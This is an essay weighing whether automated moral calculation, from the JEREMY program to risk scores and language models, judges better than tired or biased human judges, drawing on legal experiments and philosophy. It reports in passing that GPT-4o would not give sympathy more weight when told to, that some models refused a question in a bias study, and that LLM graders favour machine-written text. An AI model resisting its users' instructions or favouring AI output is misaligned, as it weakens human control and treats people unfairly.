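# Can automated moral calculation outperform human judgement under bias, fatigue and time pressure?

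## What is being claimed, and what would count as doing better?

Researchers in machine ethics, a field between computer science and philosophy, try to build machines that behave in ethically acceptable ways or help people to do so. Some have argued that a machine might even be better than a person at working out what is right. People get tired, hurry, favour their friends and often settle on the first decent option that comes to mind, whereas a computer adds up a column of figures the same way at any hour. *Moral calculation* here means reaching a verdict on what ought to be done by applying a procedure to described facts. The procedure may be written by a programmer or learned from examples.

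Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) gave a clear early statement of the claim in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*. The team, an ethicist and two computer scientists, had programmed a theory called hedonistic act utilitarianism, which says that the right act is the available one with the best expected balance of pleasure over displeasure for everyone affected. They wrote that an ideal version of their program "might well have an advantage over a human being" in following the theory, because it can be programmed to do the arithmetic strictly where a person would estimate, to be impartial, and to consider all possible actions. They concluded that machines can follow the theory at least as well as people "and perhaps even better, given the same data" that people would need.

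That claim is fairly modest. It concerns an ideal program, and the one they had written was not ideal. It also concerns only how well a machine follows one particular theory, which the same article goes on to reject because it clashes with moral intuition. The article then presents another program, MedEthEx, built on several duties. The claim also assumes that somebody has already gathered the facts. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *Philosophical Concerns with Machine Ethics*, repeat this condition, noting that a human being would also need to know how intense each pleasure is and how long it lasts. A writer for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, citing the Andersons' work, drops these qualifications and holds that a machine's computation of utility is more reliable than human moral arithmetic "could ever be". This is much harder to defend, because even with perfect arithmetic a verdict is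 only as reliable as the facts that went into it.

### Moral arithmetic, from Bentham to JEREMY

The idea of moral calculation is older than computers. Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), the English jurist who gave utilitarianism its systematic form, set out a procedure for it in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He starts with one of the people whose interests an act affects most directly. He lists each pleasure and pain that the act seems to produce for that person, and values each by its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. He does the same for the further pleasures and pains that follow from those. He then subtracts the pains from the pleasures, and the balance gives the act's tendency for that person. Finally, he repeats the process for everyone else concerned and adds up the balances.

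Bentham did not expect this process to be "strictly pursued previously to every moral judgment". He wrote that people could keep it in view, and that the closer they came to it, the more exact their reasoning would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015) therefore treats the procedure as a model of the ideal calculation. Bentham also had doubts about measurement. *Bentham on Mensuration* (2013) cites a manuscript note in which he contrasts money, which divides into countable parts, with pleasure and pain, which do not. A machine might help by doing the full calculation, which Bentham conceded that people would not always do.

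The 2006 team called their program JEREMY, presumably after him. It works like this:

1. The user types in a description of an action and the name of a person whom it affects.
2. The user picks one of five estimates of how pleasant the action will be for that person, from very pleasurable to very displeasurable. The program turns the choice into 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2.
3. The user picks one of three likelihoods: very likely, somewhat likely or not very likely. These become 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2.
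4. The user repeats this for every person affected and for every action under consideration.
5. The program multiplies each pleasure score by its likelihood, adds up the products for each action, and displays the action with the highest total. If two actions tie for first place, the theory counts both as equally correct.

Of the seven circumstances on Bentham's list, JEREMY uses intensity, certainty and extent (the number of people). It omits duration, nearness in time and the two kinds of after-effect, unless the user somehow includes them in the rough estimate of pleasure. The Andersons later restored duration as a third factor in the product.

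*Towards the Ethical Robot*, which Gips first presented at a workshop in 1991, lists what a robot would need in order to reason from consequences: ways to describe the situation, generate possible actions, predict what each would lead to, and evaluate the result. With JEREMY, the user describes the situation, thinks up the actions, predicts their effects and rates how pleasant those effects will be, while the program only multiplies and adds. JEREMY therefore does not "consider all possible actions", but compares only those that somebody has typed in. Its impartiality is similarly limited, because it gives no one on the list extra weight but gives zero weight to anyone the user leaves off.

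### A worked example

Suppose someone has to choose between two actions that each affect a friend and two strangers. Action A will very likely give the friend great pleasure and is somewhat likely to displease each stranger a little. Action B will very likely please all three a little. JEREMY would score them as follows.

| | Friend | First stranger | Second stranger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
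| Action A | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.6 |
| Action B | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 2.4 |

B wins easily. But suppose the person choosing cares about the friend five times as much as about a stranger. The friend's share of A rises from 1.6 to 8.0, which makes A worth 7.0 in all. The friend's share of B rises from 0.8 to 4.0, which makes B worth 5.6. A now wins, although the facts and the arithmetic are as good as before.

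Gips gives the general form of which both sums are instances:

$$\sum_i w_i p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the amount of good that comes to person $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight that person gets. A utilitarian gives everyone equal weight. An egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, and an altruist does roughly the reverse. Gips suspects that most people give more weight to those they know better. In the example, if a friend counts $w$ times as much as anyone else, A is worth $1.6w - 1$ and B is worth $0.8w + 1.6$. The two are equal when $w$ is 3.25. B is better when $w$ is lower, so someone moderately partial to a friend still makes the same choice here as a utilitarian.

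*Partiality* means giving some people's interests more weight than others', whether or not that is justified. A utilitarian regards the factor of five as a mistake, but someone who thinks friendship creates real obligations may regard it as correct or too low. Calculating the sum cannot settle this disagreement, because the weights have to be chosen first.

The same table illustrates the other two advantages that the Andersons' team had in mind. A person who skips the sum and looks for the action that makes somebody happiest will choose A, since 1.6 is the largest single figure. Loose estimating of this kind can let one vivid benefit hide several small ones. A person who never thinks of B, and compares A only with doing nothing (which scores 0), will also choose A, even though they have added nothing wrongly and favoured nobody.

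### Three kinds of machine

JEREMY is an *explicit moral calculator*. Its programmers wrote a moral theory into it, and anyone can redo its calculations by hand. Much of the evidence on machines and human judgement is about quite different kinds of system.

A *statistical score* is a number that a fixed rule computes from recorded facts about a case. One example is the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, which American courts use to rate the risk that an arrested person will fail to appear in court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. It uses nine factors, including age and items of criminal history. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores and judges, the PSA's designers seem to have estimated the weights by logistic regression, a standard method for finding how strongly each fact is associated with a yes-or-no outcome,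 and then rounded them to make scoring easy. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues studied the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024).

A forecast of this sort does not settle what ought to be done. In Dane County, a further formula combines the three scores with other information, including how much misbehaviour the jurisdiction is willing to risk, and recommends either cash bail or a "signature bond", which means release without a deposit. Most of the moral content is in that second step. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a 20% chance of reoffending counts as high risk. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, the choice of threshold is a normative matter, so it cannot be settled by data on past defendants, however much there is.

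A *language model* is an AI system trained on text that answers questions asked in ordinary language. A user could describe actions A and B to it in a paragraph and get back a verdict with reasons. There is no form to fill in, and unlike JEREMY's programmers, the model's makers have not coded a single theory of right action into it.

The difference matters because the 2006 argument rests on what one can *program* a machine to do. JEREMY's program guarantees exact addition and equal weights. The PSA also adds exactly and applies one rule to everybody, though the recommendation built on it picks between only two options, and the recorded facts may themselves be biased. A language model may turn out to be exact, impartial and thorough, but its construction guarantees none of these, so each has to be tested.

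### What goes wrong in human judgement

*Bias* is error that leans in one direction across many decisions. *Noise* is unwanted variation between decisions on cases that should be treated alike. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate the difference with teams of friends at a shooting arcade. A biased team's shots land systematically off target, so one can guess where the next shot will go, while a noisy team's shots are scattered. Interviewed in McKinsey Quarterly, Sibony gives the example of two doctors who diagnose the same patient differently, so at least one must be wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

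In the earlier example of the friend and the strangers, someone who always counts the friend five times over has a predictable bias by the utilitarian standard. Someone who counts the friend five times over on Monday and twice over on Thursday will choose A on Monday, by 7.0 to 5.6, and B on Thursday, by 3.2 to 2.2. This variation within one person is noise. LSE's *Book Review* (2022), discussing the book on noise by the same three writers, also describes variation between people, where two people judge the same situation differently. A machine that applies a fixed rule removes both kinds of variation, but it does not remove bias. A program with the factor of five written into it would favour the friend every time.

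Noise is also harder to detect. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman says it cannot be found in any single judgement, because it is a statistical property of many. So one harsh sentence late on a Friday is not evidence of noise. A researcher needs judgements of many comparable cases, or several judgements of the same case.

Fatigue and time pressure are conditions that might produce bias or noise, not errors in themselves. *Decision fatigue* is the supposed decline in the quality of decisions after many earlier ones; whether it happens is an empirical question. *Time pressure* is a limit that forces people to decide sooner than they otherwise would. *Premature stopping* means settling on an option before considering the relevant alternatives or facts. Time pressure may cause it, but it also happens when people have plenty of time.

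Of these, only premature stopping appears in the 2006 argument, as the failure to consider all possible actions. Adding fatigue and haste is a natural extension of that argument, and Gips came close to making it in 1991. He observed that utilitarianism applies at every moment of the day, to every restaurant meal and cinema ticket. He thought that hardly any human being could keep that up, but that a robot could.

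Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the score's prediction as $f(X)$, where $X$ is the recorded facts, and a judge's prediction as $g(X, U, \varepsilon)$. $U$ stands for things the judge can see but the record lacks, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo, and $\varepsilon$ stands for irrelevant influences such as fatigue. A machine avoids $\varepsilon$ but also lacks $U$. The condition "given the same data" assumes $U$ away, which nobody can do in a courtroom. Whether the machine predicts better there depends on whether $\varepsilon$ harms the judge's predictions more than $U$ improves them.

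### Better by what standard?

The most limited standard is *faithful execution*, meaning how exactly a person or machine applies a given theory or rule. This is the standard in the 2006 claim. If the rule is equal-weight act utilitarianism, B is the right answer in the example, and whoever picks A has misapplied the rule. Anyone can check this by redoing the sum. Machines can outperform people most easily on this standard because computers are better at arithmetic, but that doesn't give anyone a reason to adopt the rule.

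*Accuracy about outcomes* is more demanding. Ben-Michael and colleagues define a judge's ability as how accurately the judge classifies what an arrested person would do if released. This works only where there is an outcome to observe, which is why Dyevre and Shahvaroughi concentrate on criminal risk and leave aside questions such as whether an award of damages was appropriate. Even for criminal risk, the share of correct predictions can mislead. If fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a useless rule that never predicts reoffending will be right more than 95% of the time. Outcomes are also only partly observed. When a judge imposes cash bail, nobody learns what that person would have done on a signature bond, which is known as the *selective labels problem*. And judges may have reasons besides prediction, such as deterrence or retribution, so a correct forecast does not guarantee a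 correct decision.

The remaining standard is *agreement with considered moral judgement*. Anderson and colleagues say that a moral theory meant to guide action should be consistent, complete and practical, and that its verdicts should agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. In Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, the Andersons credit the philosopher John Rawls with the method behind this last test. Rawls's method, "reflective equilibrium", is to generalise from intuitions about particular cases, test the generalisation on further cases, and repeat this until principle and intuition agree.

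This standard is based on people's judgements, so no machine could outperform everyone on it, though one could outperform a particular person on a particular day. Someone at the end of a long shift may decide differently than they would with time to think and the options and facts laid out. A program might come closer to that considered judgement than the tired person does.

The three standards can give different answers about a single choice. If the person in the example had promised the friend to do A, many people would conclude on reflection that the promise settles the matter. A program that picks B would then have applied its theory perfectly but failed by the standard of considered judgement. If there was no promise, but the strangers turn out to enjoy A a little, contrary to the estimate, A would have produced 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 units of pleasure against 3 for B. The program would then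 have added up the estimates correctly and still picked the action with the worse outcome. A study that reports that a machine "decided better" has usually tested it against only one of these standards.

### Better than whom?

There are three candidates to compare: a machine working alone, a person working alone, and a person working with a machine. JEREMY, as built, belongs in the third category because a person supplies everything except the sum. Anderson and colleagues recommended starting with machines that advise people, partly because the public would accept them more readily and because a human user can provide the data.

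Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn against assuming that if a score predicts better than a judge, a judge will decide better with the score than without it. A score may predict reasonably well and still not outperform judges. Even if it does outperform them, it may not improve their decisions when used as advice, for instance because they routinely disregard it.

"Better with the machine" is ambiguous too. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies), distinguishes *human augmentation*, where the pair does better than the person alone, from *human–AI synergy*, where the pair does better than both the person alone and the machine alone. If the person scores 60 on a test, the machine 80 and the pair 70, that is augmentation but not synergy, because the pair scores ten points more than the person but ten fewer than the machine.

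Researchers find roughly this pattern on average. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a larger meta-analysis by the same group, pools 1,955 results and finds that people with AI outperform people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also include the AI working alone, the combination performs 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Results vary widely between studies, and the pool covers work with AI in general rather than moral decisions, so neither figure predicts how well a judge or doctor would decide a hard case with AI.

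Dane County differed from the average. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed a randomised trial there in which the judge saw the PSA in only some cases. Seeing it did not significantly improve the judge's classification of arrested people. The researchers estimated that replacing the judge with the PSA score or a language model would have made classification worse.

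## Are machines more impartial than people?

Anyone can look up the weights in JEREMY's program, but researchers have to infer a judge's. Some study courts that assign cases to judges at random. Others write a case, change one fact that should not affect the verdict, and see whether it does. Most of the evidence comes from courts, where people have promised to be impartial and their decisions are recorded.

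### How partial are human judges?

The outcome of an American asylum case can depend heavily on which judge hears it. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study by the law professors Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, compared immigration judges in the same court who heard applicants of the same nationality. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Differences between the applicants are very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

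This gap is clear evidence of noise but only weak evidence of partiality, because a strict judge may be equally strict with everybody. To show partiality, a researcher has to find that judges treat one group differently from another. Moses Shayo and Asaf Zussman did this in 2011 for Israeli small claims courts, where claims are assigned to Arab and Jewish judges effectively at random. They found that judges favoured litigants of their own ethnicity, and did so more strongly after a year of more terrorism near the court.

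Irrelevant numbers also affect sentencing. An *anchor* is an uninformative number that pulls someone's estimate towards it. In 2006 Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before proposing a sentence for a fictional shoplifter. Those who rolled a high total proposed an average of about eight months on probation, and those who rolled a low total proposed about five. Anchoring can favour one side when that side chooses the number, as a prosecutor does when demanding a particular sentence, though a number from dice favours no one in particular.

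Sympathy can even influence rulings on abstract points of law. Researchers report on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, that judges in their experiments were more likely to find a jail's compulsory strip searches unconstitutional when the plaintiff was a female student arrested at a protest than when he was a man arrested for a violent crime. The judges knew their ruling would apply to every inmate. In another experiment, judges were more willing to admit drug evidence when the police had found several bags of heroin than when they had found two marijuana cigarettes, although the legal question was the same.

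### The war crimes appeal

*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports an experiment that researchers later repeated with a language model. US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The briefs focused on one easily understood legal issue. Spamann and Klöhn varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic or unsympathetic, in ways that had no legal bearing on the appeal, and whether an earlier decision on the same issue (a precedent) supported the lower court's ruling or went against it. Each judge saw one of the four combinations.

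The precedent had no detectable effect on whether judges upheld the lower court's ruling, but the rates at which they upheld it differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors who were surveyed expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant's character. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but did not mention the defendant's character.

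This makes it hard to check a judge's impartiality by asking the judge. In a published conversation with Rapoport, a law professor, the federal bankruptcy judge Norton says that if the law and the evidence compel a result she dislikes, she will "hold my nose and do it". She may well do so, but the judges in the experiment also wrote as though the law had decided the case for them.

Spamann and Klöhn describe their precedent as weak, so a judge who declined to follow it was not necessarily ignoring the law. The defendant's character was irrelevant on any reading, so its influence is much stronger evidence of partiality than the missing precedent effect is of disregard for the law. The study had only 31 judges, spread over four versions of a single case. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann 2021) used the same method with 299 judges from seven countries, including China, Germany and India, and also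 randomly assigned a short, medium or long sentence as an anchor. Precedent again had a barely detectable effect, estimated to be smaller than the effects of the defendant's irrelevant attributes and of the anchors.

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) compares the 31 judges with 91 students from elite American law schools who decided the same case. Unlike the judges, the students followed the law and showed no strong response to sympathy.

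Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, then gave the case to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected its rulings and sympathy did not, which was similar to the students' pattern and the opposite of the judges' pattern. Tech.co's *Study*, a press account, reports that GPT followed precedent over 90% of the time, compared with 85% for the students.

Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by explicitly telling it to take sympathy into account. Neither approach worked. Even when GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts, it dismissed them as legally irrelevant, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a summary that the language model Claude drafted and the two professors lightly edited.

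Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to give sympathy more weight, but it did not. This resistance is welcome to someone who wants impartial rulings on points of law, but a court that wanted to show mercy in certain cases, on good legal grounds, might have had the same difficulty changing GPT-4o's decisions. An explicit moral calculator is different because a programmer can change its weights.

### The car accident

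The second comparison starts from an experiment in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2024), in which 61 federal judges decided which state's law applied to a fictitious car accident case. In the experiment, some judges sat in Wyoming, which uses a traditional rule called *lex loci delicti* and applies the law of the place where the injury happened. The others sat in South Dakota, which uses a more flexible standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. If two people who live in Nebraska crash in Kansas, the rule points to Kansas law, while the standard will usually point to Nebraska law.

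The researchers created eight versions of the case by varying the court, the roles of Kansas and Nebraska, and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was the more sympathetic party. Judges under the clear rule followed it about 77% of the time, while those under the standard reached its prescribed result less than half the time. The researchers found no evidence that sympathy affected the rulings.

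The judges still somewhat favoured the injured person, although they did not favour whichever party the researchers had made more likeable. Spamann and Klerman (2023), in *Law Matters Less Than We Thought*, note some bias in favour of plaintiffs under both the rule and the standard. In an early draft, Klerman and Spamann (2021) report that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages.

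In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave this case to GPT-5, which chose the legally correct law in every version. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did too, so neither the flexible standard nor the sympathetic party changed either model's answers. Some other language models, like the judges, departed from the law.

Press accounts have summarised the result as 100% for GPT-5 against 52% for the judges. The test used one accident in several versions, though some accounts have described it as a large collection of appeals about statutes, evidence and the constitution. The gap is real, but it measures how closely each followed the law. It can't show that GPT-5 was less swayed by sympathy than the judges, because sympathy had not swayed them.

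| | War crimes appeal | Car accident |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 31 US federal judges | 61 US federal judges |
| Effect of sympathy on judges | Large | None detected |
| Effect of the law on judges | None detected, but the precedent was weak | About 77% followed the rule, under half the standard |
| Language model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| Model's rulings | Followed precedent, ignored sympathy | Legally correct in every version |

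When judging whether a decision is "legally correct", Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, to match the earlier experiment. They concede that a judge who applies a flexible standard may be using discretion that the standard allows, and they leave open whether following the law more strictly makes a better judge.

Choosing between two states' laws is also a small part of what judges do. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, the exam that qualifies lawyers to decide public procurement disputes in Poland. The models did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written judgment, where they cited provisions wrongly and argued poorly. Newer models may well do better, but perfect marks on one kind of question are weak evidence of how well a model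 would do the rest of a judge's work.

### Where language models are biased

The evidence on groups is much less favourable to the machines. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) took 1,100 Chinese criminal case documents and changed one detail at a time, covering 65 characteristics that should not affect the sentence. These included facts about the defendant or victim, such as sex, wealth and ethnicity, and facts about the proceedings, such as the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. The researchers left out cases where a characteristic could be legally relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case. They then had each language model propose a sentence for every version.

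They measured inconsistency as the share of documents for which the proposed sentence changed when the detail changed. The average across 15 models was above 15%, even with the models' randomness at its lowest setting. Some of these changes may not be responses to the detail, since language models sometimes give different answers to identical questions even at that setting. The figure alone therefore shows unreliability, which could affect every group equally.

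To look for bias, the researchers tested whether each detail pushed sentences in a consistent direction, comparing each document only with altered versions of itself. They ran 96 such tests per model, and some were bound to look significant by chance. If a test has probability $\tau$ of a false alarm, the chance of at least $k$ false alarms in $N$ independent tests is

$$\sum_{l=k}^{N} \binom{N}{l}\,\tau^{l}(1-\tau)^{N-l}$$

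With 96 tests and a significance threshold of $\tau = 0.05$, about five false alarms are expected, and the chance of ten or more is about 2%. By this method, 14 of the 15 models had too many significant results for chance to plausibly explain. The formula assumes that the tests are independent, which is doubtful because they reuse the same documents, so the exact probabilities are less reliable than the overall pattern.

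Demographic details produced clearly more bias than other details. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models, while the victim's age had one in only a single model. Where the models were biased, their biases tended to match those of human courts. They were generally more lenient to women and harsher to defendants with a rural household registration, an official status that earlier research had linked to heavier sentences in Chinese courts.

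The models that came closest to the actual sentences were more biased. If the actual sentences contain bias, a model that predicts them well will predict the bias too. However, none of the models predicted them very well. They missed by about 65 months on average.

Hu and colleagues mostly tested small and medium-sized models that do not reason at length before answering, so newer and larger systems might do better. However, they found no sign of improvement with size or release date among the models they tested. They also did not give the altered documents to human judges, so their results show that language models are partial, but not whether the models are more or less partial than the judges whose sentences they were predicting.

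*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) compares models with people on two biases, using results from earlier studies as the human benchmark. The *halo effect* is the tendency to let one impressive trait, such as prestige, influence other judgements. The *virtuous victim effect* is the tendency to think someone morally better because they have suffered a wrong. In one story, a student lends a classmate her iPad, and in another version the classmate breaks it. The owner behaves the same way in both versions, so her moral character should get the same rating.

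| What changed in the story | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Student's iPad gets broken (change in moral rating, 9-point scale) | +0.5 | +0.5 to +1.9 |
| Company at fault is prestigious (compensation compared with an ordinary company) | 3 times | 1.57 to 3.02 times |
| Embezzler is a doctor, not a receptionist (change in sentence) | +0.67 years | −0.27 to +1.07 years |
| Expert witness comes from a state university, not an Ivy League one (change in likelihood of a death sentence, 10-point scale) | +1.5 | +0.1 to +0.6 |

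The five models included ChatGPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On average they raised the student's moral rating by about 1.1 points, roughly twice as much as people did. The halo effect was mostly weaker in the models than in people. Results from a more serious story about assault are harder to interpret, because several models refused to answer and two had already given the woman the maximum rating before anything happened to her.

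The study is small, with about ten valid answers per version, and its benchmarks come from different people who read different stories. One of its measures is also debatable, because a court that uses compensation to deter might have good reason to demand more from a large, prestigious company than from an ordinary one. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models ignore irrelevant details.

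A court that replaced all of its asylum judges with one model would remove the differences between judges, but its decisions would then depend heavily on which model it chose. For the same complaint against the same ordinary company, average compensation ranged from $8.5 million with Claude Sonnet 4 to $24.3 million with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's individual awards in the company cases ranged from $20 million to $325 million.

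Some partiality in language models has no obvious human counterpart. Karp and colleagues mention earlier research in which language models grading written answers were biased towards text produced by language models. This bias would matter wherever a model compares a person's application or argument with a machine-written one.

A statistical score applies the same formula to everyone, but that does not guarantee fair treatment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that risk scores leave out race but usually include age, and that black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white ones. A formula that adds points for youth will therefore add them more often for black defendants. Leaving out a characteristic can also be unfair. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a formula that ignores sex may overestimate women's risk of reoffending.

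### How a model can ignore sympathy and still favour groups

GPT-4o was not swayed by a sympathetic defendant, while many other models gave different sentences to rich and poor defendants. Differences in the models, legal systems and languages studied may partly explain the contrast. But both findings could hold for a single model, because they concern different kinds of question.

In the war crimes appeal, the model had to choose between two rulings, and the law favoured one of them. A small bias can go unnoticed in such a choice but show up in the length of a prison sentence. Suppose the legal arguments contribute 10 points towards upholding a conviction, a sympathetic or unsympathetic detail shifts the total by one point, and the model upholds the conviction whenever the total is above zero. The ruling will be the same with either detail, since 9 and 11 are both above zero. But if the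 model had to propose a prison sentence, and each point were worth six months, either detail would change the sentence by six months.

This fits Liu's finding that, in a task where no rule fixed the amount, ChatGPT 5 awarded 1.57 or 1.98 times as much (depending on the version) against a prestigious company as against an ordinary one. It did so even though it belongs to the same generation as the model that made no mistakes about Kansas and Nebraska.

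Training may also contribute. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, reports a 2026 lecture in which Posner argued that language models learn the "official story" of law from judges' published opinions, which present decisions as the result of legal reasoning. The judges in the war crimes experiment left the defendant's character out of their reasons, so a model trained on such reasons would learn that character doesn't matter. But if courts give women shorter sentences, that pattern appears in the sentencing records even if no judge mentions it. A model could therefore learn to argue like a formalist from the opinions and to favour some groups from the sentences.

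This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Hu and colleagues found that a person's sexual orientation could also influence the models, even though Chinese court documents do not normally record it, so some of the bias must come from elsewhere. Asking one model for both a ruling and a sentence on the same documents would help separate the effect of the question from the effect of the training.

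A model's stated reasons are therefore poor evidence of its impartiality. In the same lecture, Posner said that the reasons language models give may not be what motivates their decisions. Spamann and Klöhn found much the same in judges. But a researcher can give a model the same case a thousand times with one detail changed, which is impossible with a judge, who would remember it.

### Is partiality a defect?

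All of these experiments treat partiality as a mistake. Some philosophers think that this is right about judges but wrong about most of life.

William Godwin defended a very strict impartiality in *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793). He imagined a fire in which a rescuer can save either Archbishop Fénelon, whose writings will benefit thousands of people, or his chambermaid. Godwin held that the rescuer should save Fénelon even if the chambermaid were the rescuer's own wife or mother, because that relationship doesn't change what her life is worth.

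The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known reply in "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976). He imagines a man who can rescue only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. A moral theorist might defend the man by saying that it is permissible in such situations to save one's wife. Williams thinks a man who needed this justification would have "one thought too many", because his wife might reasonably hope he was moved simply by the fact that she was his wife. Williams also argues that people's deepest attachments give them their reason to go on living, so it is unreasonable for a moral theory to demand that they give these up whenever an impartial calculation favours doing so.

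Other philosophers defend *special obligations*, duties owed to particular people because of a relationship with them. Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing a friendship for its own sake partly means seeing the friend's needs as giving you reasons to act that a stranger's needs do not. On this view, the person in the earlier example who counts a friend five times as much as a stranger may be wrong about the factor of five, but is right to give the friend more weight.

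Impartialists have two main replies. Some utilitarians accept that people should usually look after their own family and friends, because people know those close to them best and affection makes everyone's life go better. This preserves most ordinary behaviour, but Williams would not be satisfied, since it still treats love as needing an impartial justification. The political philosopher Brian Barry argued instead that impartiality belongs to the basic rules of a society, which everyone should be able to accept on fair terms. Rules that pass this test can leave people free to favour their friends in private life while forbidding a judge to do so in court.

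I think Barry's distinction is the most useful here because it explains why some roles require impartiality from people who are rightly partial elsewhere.

A judge whose daughter is on trial has to hand the case to someone else, though nobody blames the judge for loving her. The rule exists because people have agreed to accept the court's decisions on the understanding that nobody's daughter gets special treatment. A triage officer, who decides which patients doctors treat first after a disaster, is in a similar position. The other patients have given up the chance to push ahead for themselves or their relatives, and an officer who puts a friend at the front of the queue takes advantage of that.

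The defence of special obligations also does little to justify the judges' partiality in the experiments. They had no relationship with the war crimes defendant, the student protester or the injured driver. They were responding to strangers who seemed more or less likeable, and neither Williams nor Scheffler argues that a stranger's likeability creates a duty. Favouring one's own ethnic group is a harder case, because some people believe they owe more to their own community. But the Israeli judges had taken on a role that required them to hear Arab and Jewish claims on the same terms.

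Outside official roles, giving everyone equal weight can be wrong. Suppose someone asks a machine whether to spend Saturday helping a friend move house or volunteering for a charity that would help more people. A machine that counts everyone equally will recommend the charity, and someone who believes in special obligations will think it has left out the most important fact, the friendship. Gips's weighted sum could give the friend a higher weight, but the machine would then have to distinguish between people acting as friends and people acting as officials, because extra weight that is appropriate when deciding whether to help a friend move would be corrupt in a judge's ruling.

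## Does fatigue spoil human judgement, and do machines stay steady?

A judge who favours nobody can still treat similar cases differently at different times of day. The best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole hearings. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days. Each judge sat with a criminologist and a social worker, heard between 14 and 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each. Breaks for a late-morning snack and lunch divided each day into three sessions.

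Prisoners won about 65% of cases at the start of a session and almost none by the end, but their success rate returned to about 65% after the meal. Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions had worn the judges down, and that tired judges fell back on the easier option of leaving things as they were. They had some evidence that refusing was easier, since a refusal took 5.2 minutes and ran to 47 words on average, while a ruling for the prisoner took 7.4 minutes and ran to 90. The people involved seemed unaware of the pattern, as 15 of the 16 board members the researchers asked said that the order of cases made no difference to the rulings.

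The researchers could not randomly assign cases to times of day. They argued that the order was effectively random, because it depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived and the judge chose when to take a break without knowing what the next case was. They also adjusted for the seriousness of the crime, the time served, previous prison terms and whether the prisoner had a place on a rehabilitation programme. But they could adjust only for what they had recorded, so their conclusion depends heavily on whether the order really was arbitrary.

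The famous fall to zero is also partly due to the choice to graph 95% of the cases in each session. With 80% of the cases, the drop is about 45 percentage points instead of 65, according to the researchers' supporting information.

### Could a judge who never tires produce the same pattern?

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people who worked on the hearings and concluded that the order of cases was not random. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, sets out their objections. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and it usually heard prisoners who had no lawyer at the end of the session. These prisoners made up about a third of the cases and won 15% of the time, while those with a lawyer won 35% of the time. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard also suspected that lawyers with several clients presented their strongest cases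 first.

In their published reply, Danziger and colleagues said case order still predicted the rulings after they added legal representation to all their analyses. They got the same result after removing postponed cases, which they had originally counted as refusals. They found only 43 occasions when one lawyer had two or three clients on the same day, too few to create the jumps after meals. They also denied that the board grouped cases by prison, though they had data on this for only five days. Chatziathanasiou objects that they never said how much the effect shrank once they took lawyers into account.

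However, legal representation is unlikely to explain the whole decline. If every session had begun with only represented prisoners and ended with only unrepresented ones, the success rate would have fallen by 20 points, from 35% to 15%, based on Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's averages.

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, found another cause that could account for more. He simulated a judge who decides every case correctly and never gets tired. He generated 10,000 cases in random order, 36% of which deserved a favourable ruling, and set the favourable ones to take longer on average, as they had in Israel. The judge works in sessions of up to an hour. If the next case would run past the hour, she takes her break before hearing it.

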